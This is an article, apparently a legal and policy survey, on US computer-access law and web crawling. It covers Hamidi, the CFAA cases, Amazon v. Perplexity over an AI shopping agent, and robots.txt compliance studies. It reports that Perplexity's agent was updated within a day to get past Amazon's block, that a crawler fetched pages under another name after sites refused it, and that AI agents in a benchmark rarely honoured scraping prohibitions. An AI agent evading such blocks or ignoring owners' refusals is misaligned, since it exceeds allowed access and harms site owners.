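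### Emails to Intel's employees

Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails over 21 months criticizing how Intel treated its employees. Some went to as many as 35,000 addresses. He took people off the list if they asked, but when Intel told him in writing to stop, he sent another round. He also switched computers to get past Intel's blocks. The emails did not slow Intel's system, but Intel complained that its employees lost working time reading and discussing them.

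Hamidi won 4–3 in the California Supreme Court (*Intel v. Hamidi*, 2003). Justice Werdegar wrote for the majority that reading an unpleasant letter does not injure the mailbox. She also refused to count the hours Intel's technicians spent blocking the emails, because an owner could then create an injury just by trying to prevent one. Intel had to show "some measurable loss" from the use of its computers. Werdegar read Whyte's decision as resting on the threat of overload. She wrote that he would have been wrong about California law if he had meant that any unauthorized use of a server was enough.

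The court in *Intel v. Hamidi* left internet providers free to sue bulk advertisers whose mail overburdens their machines. The subtitle of Holland & Knight's newsletter *Intel Corporation v. Hamidi* (2003), "Spamming Is Not a Trespass in California", therefore goes too far.

Justice Brown, dissenting, imagined a candidate who paints a slogan in washable paint on a rival's campaign cars. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, the rival could not get a court order unless the paint raised the cars' fuel consumption or lowered their resale value. Her objection has some force, since Intel had paid for the system and had clearly refused permission. But the majority was applying the ordinary rule for movable property, under which the owner's protection against harmless interference like this is to block it.

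Under *Hamidi*, a harmless entry into a server is not a trespass, much as a harmless entry into the low air is not one under the Restatement. Treating Intel's computers as land would not have changed the result, because in California an intangible intrusion, such as an electromagnetic field, is a trespass to land only if it does physical damage, although it may be a nuisance. Homeowners beside an Air Force runway lost in *Batten* because of a similar distinction between noise and entry. Intel had also sued Hamidi for nuisance, but dropped that claim. One advantage of nuisance in crawler cases is that judges could weigh the amount of traffic without deciding whether a request "enters" anything, though they would first have to extend the claim from land to machines.

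### Authorization and the CFAA

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US federal law, applies to anyone who deliberately accesses a protected computer "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access" to it, and obtains information as a result. In practice, any computer connected to the internet is protected. Offenders can go to prison even if they don't harm the computer. Victims can also sue, but they must show damage or loss, which the U.S. Supreme Court has interpreted as technological harm such as corrupted files.

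Congress wrote the first version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1984 to cover government computers and those that held financial or national security information. Nobody could use these without permission, and a House committee compared the crime to "breaking and entering". In 1996 Congress extended the law to almost every other computer, including web servers that send pages to anyone who requests them. It did not define "authorization", so judges had to decide who lacks it.

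*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) involved pages that required a password. Power Ventures ran a site that brought together a person's accounts on several social networks. Its users gave it their Facebook passwords, and it used Facebook data to send mass messages promoting itself. Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but Power got around the blocks and continued. The Ninth Circuit held that Power was entering without authorization from the time it received the letter, even though the users had consented. The judges compared Power to a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe-deposit box and then walks into the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw him out, even though his friend still wants him to open the box. *Amazon v. Perplexity* later raised the same conflict between a company's refusal and its users' consent, this time over an AI shopping agent.

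In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant with a valid login for a license-plate database looked up a plate in exchange for money, although his department's policy barred personal use. The U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because that phrase covers only parts of a computer that are off limits to the user. Justice Barrett called the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" and warned that if breaking a computer-use policy were a crime, millions of otherwise law-abiding people would be criminals. Justice Thomas, dissenting, compared the sergeant to a valet who is given the keys to park a customer's car and takes it for a joyride.

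In a footnote to Barrett's opinion, the Court left open whether a gate must be a technical barrier or can also be a contract or policy. EFF, a digital rights group, calls the footnote "a bit odd" because most of the opinion points toward technical barriers. It also reports that Orin Kerr, a Berkeley law professor, suggested Barrett may have needed the ambiguity to keep six votes. Kerr had urged the justices to adopt a test based on technical limits, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*.

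hiQ Labs copied LinkedIn profiles that their owners had made visible to everyone, and sold employers predictions about which of their staff were likely to be recruited away. LinkedIn's robots.txt file barred most crawlers, and its systems blocked about 95 million automated attempts to copy data every day. In May 2017 it sent hiQ a letter demanding that it stop. hiQ sued, and a trial judge ordered LinkedIn to let it back in while the case went on.

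The Ninth Circuit upheld that order in 2019 and again in 2022, after *Van Buren*. Judge Berzon reasoned that authorization matters only where people ordinarily need permission. A password-protected site has a gate that may be up or down, but a public page has no gate. LinkedIn's ban on hiQ was like a shopping mall banning a visitor, and it did not turn hiQ's visits into break-ins. She also noted that LinkedIn did not own the profiles and was developing a product similar to hiQ's. The judges feared that letting such companies decide who may copy public data might create "information monopolies".

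The hiQ ruling was preliminary. The court decided only that hiQ had raised serious questions about the CFAA, and it left open a trespass claim where copying does demonstrable harm. Judges outside the Ninth Circuit are free to disagree.

hiQ and Power Ventures had done many of the same things. Each had received a letter and each had faced technical blocks, but only Power had used passwords to reach pages that were closed to the public. Under these two decisions, a refusal has force under the CFAA only where the owner has already closed the door to people in general. That is hard on a small site that wants to be public, because the surest way to exclude one crawler is to make every reader log in. LinkedIn made this complaint. The judges answered that a site could still use technical measures against harmful visitors.

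### Breaking a website's terms

A website's terms of use are a contract, and breaking a contract is usually not a crime. The court in *Power Ventures* said that a breach of the terms, "without more", does not violate the CFAA. The owner may still sue for breach, but must show that the other side agreed to the terms and that the terms cover what it did.

Bright Data, a company that sells data collected from the web, copied Facebook and Instagram pages that anyone could see without logging in. It had also held accounts on both sites, and in *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024) Meta argued that the terms attached to those accounts forbade the copying. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had copied anything while logged in. Judge Edward Chen, who had also ordered LinkedIn to restore hiQ's access, read the terms as governing what people do as users and found no breach. Meta dropped the rest of the case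 soon afterward.

LinkedIn did better with its contract than with the CFAA. hiQ had accepted a user agreement that forbade automated copying, and late in 2022 Chen ruled that hiQ had broken it. The case ended that December with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. *hiQ* shows only that copying public pages is probably not a federal computer crime, though people often cite it as proof that such copying is legal.

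Contracts have their own limits. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, examine the terms that AI companies attach to their products, many of which forbid using the output to train competing models. They point out that terms bind only people who deal with the company, so they don't restrict a stranger who finds the output online. Some courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material not protected by copyright. Both limits also apply when a website uses its terms to keep out an AI company's crawlers.

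### Whether a website is a place

Some scholars think the law should treat websites like land, as the word "site" suggests. Richard Epstein, writing to the court in *Hamidi* on behalf of several industry groups, argued that judges should treat a server like a field, so that any unauthorized contact would be a trespass even if it did no harm. He expected most owners to keep welcoming visitors because they gain from being easy to reach. If an owner refused, the two sides could negotiate a license. eBay's dealings with the auction sites support his view.

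Mark Lemley, writing for a group of law professors, replied that under Epstein's rule, anyone sending an email would need permission from the recipient and from the owner of every server it passed through. Dan Hunter, another law professor, used Heller's idea of the anticommons and asked whether emailing a colleague a cartoon would become a trespass if the university banned jokes. Lawrence Lessig argued that a network on which machines had to negotiate before every visit would be worth less to everyone, including eBay. The California Supreme Court described this debate but left the question to the legislature, because it thought judges would be "acting rashly" to treat servers as land while the matter was so uncertain.

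Each side is right about a different kind of message. Nobody can find the owners of all the machines that will carry an email, but Bidder's Edge could easily find eBay. A search engine that copies millions of sites is more like an airline, because both have too many owners to ask individually.

Adam MacLeod (2021), in *Cyber Trespass and Property Concepts*, thinks both sides have focused on too narrow a claim. The common law had several kinds of trespass, each protecting a different property right, and he sees no reason to treat every online wrong as trespass to chattels. On his view, using a stolen password and flooding a server with requests could be different wrongs with different tests. That would avoid some strained arguments about harm, but judges would have to decide which test applies to a crawler that does neither.

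David Atkinson's *In the Mood to Exclude* (2025) argues for reviving trespass to chattels against companies that copy websites to train or run AI systems. He says courts have looked at the content and the server but overlooked the website itself, which he treats as personal property with the domain name as its entrance. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit recognized a domain name as property that its holder can control exclusively. Atkinson compares a website to a backpack whose owner can let her friends look inside without allowing a stranger to unzip it and copy a poem she keeps there.

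Atkinson bases his argument about harm on the Restatement, which covers damage to an item's "condition, quality, or value". Human readers may see an advertisement, subscribe or donate, but bots do almost none of these things. When an AI product answers a question using a site's text, fewer people visit the site, and it loses value even if its server runs perfectly. Atkinson would protect owners only against those who bypass a real technical barrier, and he does not count a login box that merely pops up over the page. His proposal would give public websites something like the CFAA's gate, but enforced by private lawsuits, with no criminal penalties.

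Under *Hamidi*, though, a court would ask what happened to the server. Werdegar held that lost staff time was not an injury to Intel's computers, and doubted that an internet provider's lost goodwill was an injury to the provider's computers. In 2022 a California appeals court rejected a trespass claim by two people who said that insurers and investigators had copied their confidential litigation files from another company's computer system, because they had not alleged the required kind of injury.

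Atkinson is right that the Restatement lists value separately. But most of the loss he describes comes from what an AI company does with the text after copying it. A student who read the page and posted a good summary would draw away some of the same readers. The more the claim depends on copying, the more it resembles a copyright claim, and federal copyright law overrides equivalent state claims. Whyte allowed eBay's claim because it concerned the use of eBay's machines. Atkinson also reports that AI crawlers are adding to server loads and hosting bills. That evidence would help an owner more in court, if she could show what the crawlers had cost her.

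### Visitors to Ann's online shop

Suppose Ann sells cheese through a website. Anyone can see her prices, but customers have to log in to see their orders. The site has terms of use, but most visitors have never agreed to them. The table shows how a California court would probably have treated different visitors in 2025.

| What the visitor reaches | Notice from Ann | Load on the server | Likely outcome |
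|---|---|---|---|
| Public prices | None | Trivial | Ann has no claim |
| Public prices | A letter and an IP block | Trivial | Probably no CFAA violation, and no trespass without measurable or threatened loss |
| Public prices | A letter and an IP block | About 1.5%, with imitators likely | Uncertain; Ann could win under *eBay* if she proves that overload is a real threat |
| Public prices | A letter | Heavy enough to slow the shop | Trespass to chattels |
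| Public prices, copied by a company that agreed to terms forbidding it | The terms | Trivial | Breach of contract, if the terms cover copying while logged out |
| A customer's orders, with the customer's password and consent | None | Trivial | Probably no CFAA violation |
| A customer's orders, with the customer's password and consent | A letter and an IP block | Trivial | CFAA violation under *Power Ventures* |
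| A customer's orders, with a stolen password | None needed | Trivial | CFAA violation |
| Order records, opened by an employee who may view them but does so for a forbidden purpose | A written policy | Trivial | No CFAA violation under *Van Buren*, though Ann could fire the employee |

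## AI agents that act for a user with an account

In *Power Ventures*, users' consent did not protect a company that kept entering their Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. In August 2026 the same appeals court sided with the maker of an AI agent that shopped on Amazon with its users' consent but against Amazon's wishes. The main difference between the cases was whose computer sent the messages.

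In delegated access, an agent uses a website on behalf of a person who is entitled to use it. Suppose Ben has an account at Ann's online cheese shop and asks an agent to log in and reorder his cheddar. Ann is happy to serve Ben, but she has told the company that makes the agent to stay away. If the visit counts as Ben's, Ann has already allowed it, but if it counts as the company's, the company is using Ben's login despite her refusal.

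### Amazon tells Perplexity to keep out

The startup Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. Its optional AI agent, the Assistant, browses and shops when the user asks. According to *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not let Perplexity's AI products use the Amazon store.

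PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's version of events before it sued. A Perplexity executive denied that Comet was an agent, although the company advertised it as one. On August 19, 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got past it. In September, Amazon complained twice to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas.

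In a cease-and-desist letter sent on October 31, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet gave shoppers worse service, for example by not offering to add an item to an existing delivery. It also objected that Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security, and that Comet was evading Amazon's attempts to identify it.

The dispute over identification was the hardest to settle. Amazon wanted the label on Comet's requests to show when the Assistant was active, but said it would use the label to block the Assistant, so Perplexity had a reason not to disclose this.

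In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the CFAA and a similar California law, arguing that a trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" is still unlawful (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity replied in a blog post that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor" (Customer Experience Dive). Perplexity also said that users' login details stayed on their own devices and that Amazon was mainly interested in showing them advertisements (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

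Amazon compared Comet to a food delivery app, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But a delivery app brings in orders from people who may never have dealt with the restaurant, while Comet's user already has an Amazon account. In that respect Comet is closer to a personal assistant. Unlike with human assistants, though, one company with its own commercial interests designs and directs Comet for every user.

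### How the Assistant shops

Suppose a user who has already logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to find some batteries.

1. Comet requests a page from Amazon's server, as any browser would, and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it, along with the user's request, to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's AI system analyzes the screenshot and sends back an instruction, such as to click on a particular product.
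4. The Assistant carries out the click in the browser on the user's computer.
5. The browser asks Amazon for the next page, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

Perplexity's servers process Amazon's pages and select what to click, but only the user's computer contacts Amazon. The appeals court took this description mainly from a brief by EFF, the browser maker Mozilla and three other groups. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the judges found the description consistent with what both companies had told them.

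### The courts disagree about who entered

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided, to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts. She relied on *Power Ventures* and found "strong evidence" of unauthorized access, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), though she thought the question was close. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, read her order as a step toward requiring permission from both the user and the platform. Under that requirement, Ben's consent would not help the agent's maker once Ann had refused.

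The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold about a week later, before it took effect. According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the June hearing that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

On August 4 the panel rejected that view and canceled the injunction. Judge Milan Smith began with *Van Buren*, in which the Supreme Court defined access as entering a computer or some part of it. Perplexity's servers had not entered Amazon's, because the two never communicated. Smith also concluded that Perplexity had not entered by using the Assistant as its tool. The user had entered, with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity did not enter merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the CFAA applies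 to "whoever" gains access, which Smith took to mean a person, and the Assistant is a tool.

Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers played an active role, since they sent the Assistant instructions on what to do in password-protected parts of the store. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in a shopper's address at checkout. Smith did not choose between these descriptions.

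Earlier cases did not give him a clear answer. In *Power Ventures*, the judges assumed that the company accessed Facebook and mainly discussed whether it had permission. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial judge found that a browser extension did not gain access by collecting data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) notes that the panel thought the Assistant did more than collect data passively.

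Smith's point that the Assistant is not a person does little to support the result. The statutory definition of "person" he cited includes companies, and a burglar who sends a remote-controlled robot through a window has still broken in. A better reason is that the user decided to enter the site, had already logged in, and started the task, even though Perplexity decided how to carry it out. That reason would apply equally if the browser ran on Perplexity's computers, yet Smith relied heavily on where the messages came from.

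He also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability. The rule matters in civil cases too, because the CFAA has the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers illegally, its users might be guilty of helping, and Smith doubted that Congress meant to criminalize people who shop with an AI browser.

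California's law defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer's logical functions, and also covers people who cause unauthorized access. Smith held that the claim failed anyway because the user was still the one accessing Amazon. His reasoning is weaker here, since a company that tells a browser which button to press has arguably caused the input.

Amazon also had to show that it would suffer harm that money could not repair. Smith thought a worse shopping experience was too abstract a harm, and that users who had chosen the Assistant would blame the Assistant rather than Amazon. Amazon's evidence of a security risk was limited. Smith wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

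### What Amazon can still do

The ruling is narrow. Smith wrote that the court was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and that it had considered only this product's access under these statutes. He left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, such as for trespass. In a footnote he added that Amazon could still regulate its store through its terms of service for users. The ruling also does not require Amazon to serve the Assistant, so Amazon may keep blocking it, but Perplexity probably does not break the CFAA by getting around the block.

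Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists other claims Amazon might bring, including trespass to chattels, interference with its contracts, and violation of the federal ban on bypassing digital locks that protect copyrighted works. Trespass looks weak on the known facts, because Amazon would have to show harm to its servers under *Intel v. Hamidi*, and an agent buying batteries doesn't have to load more pages than a person would.

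Contract law fits Amazon's complaint better, but Amazon's customers are the ones who agreed to its terms. Amazon could close their accounts or even sue them, though few retailers want to sue their customers. To use the terms against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had agreed to them or had wrongly led users to break them.

In comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that if websites relied more on contracts to keep agents out, ordinary people could incur serious liability by visiting a site without first checking its rules. But he also asks why the law should not back Amazon's clearly stated wishes. He expects site owners to need some power of this kind against attackers and to claim more of it than they need.

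On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case went back to Chesney's court.

Amazon then changed its approach, and on September 20 it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating the Conditions of Use that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accused Muse of hiding its identity and apparently storing customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

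The next day Amazon filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law rather than the hacking statutes. Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon is referring to the claim that those servers never contact its own, and can prove that claim false, the August ruling would lose its factual basis.

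### If the agent worked differently

If Ben's agent ran in a browser on the company's servers instead of on his laptop, he would give the company his login, and Ann's server would receive messages from the company's machines. Those facts resemble those in *Power Ventures*, so the company would probably be liable if it continued after Ann sent a letter telling it to stop. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that offer agents to avoid such direct connections.

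The company could argue, though, that Ben would be the visitor wherever the browser ran. Goldman recalls the *Cablevision* case, about a service that let customers record television programs on the cable company's machines. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. Ann would receive the same order either way, but if the browser ran on its machines, the company would hold many customers' logins, and a thief who broke in could take them all.

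Even when an agent runs on the user's own computer, it can be unclear who is responsible for its visits if the company does more to help. In 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against RMG, whose software let ticket brokers grab scarce tickets. As Goldman understands it, the brokers operated the software, but RMG relayed their requests through many of its own IP addresses to avoid blocks. He thinks companies that do enough for their users will cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become legally responsible for the visit.

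Suppose instead that Ben's agent runs on his laptop and works unattended for a week. Smith noted that the Assistant could not operate wholly independently, and Ropes & Gray reads the opinion as leaving open whether a more autonomous agent would change the result. How much the agent decides probably matters more than how long it runs. If Ben tells it to buy Ann's cheddar whenever the price falls below $10 a pound, he has decided to enter her shop. If he asks only for good cheese at a good price, and the company's AI model picks Ann's shop, the company has a larger part in the decision.

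The CFAA also requires intentional access, and Ben can hardly have intended to visit a shop he had never heard of. Intent is even harder to show when an agent goes beyond its instructions, since neither Ben nor the company may have wanted what it did.

The case for delegated access fails if the company uses one person's login for many others. Suppose Ann's shop offers discounts to paying members, and the company puts a thousand strangers' orders through Ben's membership. The strangers have no permission from Ann to pass on to an agent, and Ben cannot grant it on her behalf. The company also chooses whose order goes through his account, so it would struggle to argue that only its users, not the company itself, had entered the shop. Amazon made a related complaint when it accused Perplexity of misusing the benefits of Amazon's paid Prime membership.

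### A presumption in favor of the user's agent

Less than three weeks before the Ninth Circuit's decision, Pattison and colleagues argued that platforms have too much freedom to shut agents out. They proposed three principles.

The first is delegation. If Ben may use a service, he should normally be able to use it through an authenticated agent, because the agent is only his means of exercising a right he already has. The paper therefore calls for a strong presumption against blocking such agents.

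Under the transparency principle, agents should state their purpose and whom they act for, and platforms should disclose how they treat agents. The third principle, proportional restriction, allows a platform to limit agents only to prevent concrete harms, and only by the least restrictive means that works.

Pattison and colleagues distinguish agents from the bots that existing rules were designed to stop. Those bots mostly did things no human visitor could do, such as copying a competitor's entire price list, and usually served the company that sent them. An agent can stick to tasks its user could do by hand. It could also give ordinary people some of the help the rich get from lawyers and brokers, for instance by challenging an unfair charge or negotiating better terms.

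Both Amazon and Perplexity would fall short of these principles. Perplexity hid the Assistant from Amazon, and Amazon refused all unapproved agents instead of addressing particular harms. Concern about password theft could justify barring agents that store passwords, and concern about overload could justify limiting requests per minute.

Transparency won't work without proportional restriction. An honest label makes an agent easy to block, so its maker has little reason to provide one unless platforms must let well-behaved agents in. Platforms have little reason to welcome visitors who may be hiding their identity. Pattison and colleagues describe the resulting arms race. Sites add automated tests to check that visitors are human, such as Cloudflare's free Turnstile, and agents get through by operating an ordinary browser where the user is already logged in. An executive at the social network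 X threatened to ban users who experimented with such agents.

The weak point of the delegation principle is the step from a right to use a service to a right to use it by any method. A gym member can send a friend to buy his groceries, but not to exercise in his place. The principle is therefore most convincing for ordinary purchases, where the shop gets the same money for the same goods, and much less convincing for a dating site, whose members expect to be talking to one another.

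Even a shop may object to agents. Perplexity says Amazon wants to show users advertisements, and an agent that ignores them may reduce Amazon's income. Many disputes would depend on whether lost advertising is a "concrete harm". If it is, most commercial sites could exclude agents, and if it isn't, some might raise prices or charge for accounts. Pattison and colleagues write mainly from the consumer's point of view and say they are not trying to balance every relevant interest. They also accept that agents may collude, cause cascading failures or serve their users unreliably.

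### Bargaining over who may automate an account

Zhang and Xu (2026) model the dispute economically in *Delegation Rights*. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated agent use the privileges she already has. She must be able to withdraw this authority, and the agent must act in her name and stay within her permissions. The right concerns only how she uses the account. It gives the agent's maker no claim against the platform and does not cover bypassing security checks or ignoring limits on the rate of requests.

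The three parties in the model are the user, the agent's maker and the platform. Each invests before knowing exactly how the agent or the site will change, so they cannot write a complete contract in advance. They bargain over the gains afterwards, and whoever controls automated use has the stronger position.

To illustrate the effect, suppose a company can spend $24,000 adapting its agent to Ann's shop, and the agent will then produce $60,000 of benefits for the company, the customers and Ann to divide. Zhang and Xu assume that each party receives its Shapley value, which is the amount it adds on joining the deal, averaged over every order in which the parties could join one at a time.

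If Ann can veto the agent, the deal produces nothing until all three have joined. Whoever joins last adds the whole $60,000. Each party joins last in a third of the possible orders, so each receives $20,000. The company would lose $4,000 by investing, so it does not invest, and Ann loses her $20,000 as well. Economists call this hold-up. Ann would gain by promising the company a larger share, but the company cannot be sure that she would keep the promise after it had spent the money.

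Now suppose customers have a right to use the agent, and that they and the company could produce $48,000 of benefits without Ann's cooperation. She adds $12,000 if she joins last and nothing otherwise, so her average contribution is $4,000. The customers and the company split the other $56,000 equally. The company's $28,000 covers its costs, so it goes ahead.

This creates a different problem if the agent also causes $10,000 of harm to Ann and her other customers, perhaps by leaking data. Even if the company could prevent that harm by spending $3,000 on safeguards, it would have no reason to, since other people bear the loss. The total gain is then $26,000, after subtracting the $24,000 investment and the $10,000 of harm.

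Zhang and Xu's third option, certified delegation, protects only agents that meet checkable standards on matters such as authorization, security and request rate. Ann could refuse an agent without the safeguards but not one that had them. The company would spend the extra $3,000 and still come out $1,000 ahead, and the total gain would rise to $33,000.

A platform veto is better when the harm is large and hard to prevent. If the agent did $50,000 of harm and no safeguard worked, a right to use it would leave everyone together $14,000 worse off. Zhang and Xu expect a veto to make more sense where agents threaten the platform's infrastructure, people's identities or the privacy of others. On a messaging service, for example, Ben's agent would read messages from friends who never agreed to share them with the agent's maker. A user's right works better where most of the value comes from the user's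 effort and the agent's skill, and where users could get around a ban anyway.

Their simulations also use invented values, so they do not estimate the stakes in any real dispute. The practical difficulty with certification is deciding what counts as a safety standard. A limit on the rate of requests may protect a server, make a rival's agent too slow to be useful, or, as Zhang and Xu acknowledge, do both. Somebody would also have to keep checking the agents, because companies can change them quickly, as Perplexity did with Comet within a day of Amazon's first block.

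## Crawlers and a site owner's stated refusal

The flyer acquitted of trespass in Pennsylvania in 1922 could argue that he had not known the landowner objected. A company that crawls websites has no such excuse, because a site owner can state a refusal in one line of text at a standard address that any crawler can check. That line has little legal force in the United States so far, but in Europe it can make later copying unlawful.

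### How robots.txt works

robots.txt is a file in which a website states which crawlers may fetch which pages. Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, as automated programs began to strain web servers. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary body that writes technical standards for the internet, published a formal version. A crawler that follows the standard asks for this file before it asks for anything else on the site. Ann's cheese shop might publish this one:

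```
# Please don't train AI on our recipes.
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /orders/
Crawl-delay: 30
```

"User-agent" identifies a crawler by the label it sends with its requests. GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data, and the slash after "Disallow" stands for the whole site. The asterisk covers every crawler the file does not name, so Google's may fetch Ann's prices and recipes but not her order pages. The last line is a request that crawlers wait 30 seconds between pages. Such requests are common but not part of the standard. Crawlers skip the first line, a comment for human readers. Chang and He (2025), in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*, note that some sites put their terms of service in such comments.

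Ann can refuse only by crawler and by page. She cannot allow copying for a search index and forbid it for AI training unless the company sends a separate crawler for each purpose. She cannot set a price, and she has to learn the name of each new crawler she wants to single out. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a file that would also cover consent and payment, adds that publishers who block commercial training crawlers often block archives and researchers too.

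The server doesn't enforce robots.txt, so it sends a crawler the same pages whether or not its operator programmed it to read the file. A crawler can also return under another name after Ann has refused it. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, reported that Perplexity was doing this to fetch pages from sites that had refused its declared crawler.

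### How many sites refuse

In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked which AI crawlers the million most popular websites refused in August and September of that year. GPTBot was the most refused of the crawlers they compared, with 10.6% of sites closed to it entirely. Refusals were more common among the most popular sites, at 13.4% of the top 100,000 and 25.2% of the top thousand.

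Owners of ordinary sites refuse much less often. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million sites in Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic in October 2026, looking for any machine-readable or written objection to AI training. The share of sites with an objection ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

The Czech figure is weak evidence of what Czech shopkeepers want. Between August and September 2026, Shoptet, which hosts online shops, appears to have added a line refusing AI training to its customers' robots.txt files. Merchants can change the setting, but about 60% of Czech Shoptet shops carry the line. Without those shops, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84%. Where owners must turn on a refusal themselves, as on the website builder Squarespace, at most 2.1% do. Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets for its users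 "delegated consent".

These figures are probably too low because Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, an archive of the web that many AI developers train on. A site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler rarely gets into the archive. To measure the gap, Lawenda drew 10,000 names at random from the official Slovak register. Of the sites that responded, 4.30% refused, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list.

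### How many crawlers comply

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested compliance on a busy Duke University website in early 2025. They rotated four versions of robots.txt, each for two weeks. The first was the site's usual file, which had almost no limits, the second asked for a 30-second wait, the third opened only one folder to most crawlers, and the fourth closed the whole site to them. The table shows what share of each crawler's requests followed each rule.

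| Crawler | 30-second wait | One folder only | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, fetches pages for a user) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity, search) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple, search) | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance, training) | 40% | 0% | 3% |
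| Headless Chrome (a browser run by a program) | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Average of all crawler categories | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Crawlers complied less with stricter rules on average, but the largest American AI companies' training crawlers obeyed a complete ban. The first column overstates the rule's effect, because many crawlers already waited 30 seconds between pages before the rule was introduced. Some of the visits that broke the rules probably came from programs using a more compliant crawler's name, and the table omits programs posing as ordinary browsers.

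Compliance also depends on policies that a company can change. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up two websites and put questions about them to AI search services between September and November 2026. Of the fetchers that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use to answer a user's question, only Anthropic's requested robots.txt. ChatGPT-User never requested it, though it had obeyed Duke's total ban the year before. xAI's fetcher presented itself as an ordinary browser and sent a median of six requests per question, from more than a thousand networks. The test sites welcomed all crawlers, so the experiment shows which fetchers read the file but not how each company would treat a refusal. But a fetcher that never reads the file can obey it only if the company has collected the rules some other way.

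OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" because a human starts each of these visits. Perplexity made much the same argument about its shopping agent. The argument is fair for the person who asked, but weaker for later uses of the page. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI kept the pages and used them to answer other people's questions. Those people get answers from a stored copy, as they would from a search engine, and search engines have long accepted that robots.txt applies to them.

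AI agents asked to scrape a site rarely check whether the owner has refused permission. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested six agents on 1,626 websites that explicitly prohibit scraping. Given a plain request to collect data, five of the six almost never held back, and the sixth, Grok, did so 11% of the time. Claude's rate rose to about 40% when the prompt told it to respect the site's rules. When the prompt included the rules themselves, GPT, Claude and Gemini all complied more than 70% of the time, while Qwen stayed at 2.9%. Most of these agents could follow a refusal they were shown, so developers could improve compliance considerably by having the software fetch the rules first.

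### Whether ignoring the file breaks American law

Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and Mashable, used robots.txt files to tell OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, to stay off its sites. It accused OpenAI of reprogramming the crawler to ignore the files and sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim on December 15, 2025. He wrote that robots.txt files control access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn.

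Ziff Davis asked to add allegations that all reputable operators obey robots.txt files. Three days later, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Stein (2025) refused. He reasoned that the file is a request, however many companies honor it, because it stops a crawler only if the crawler's maker chooses to obey it.

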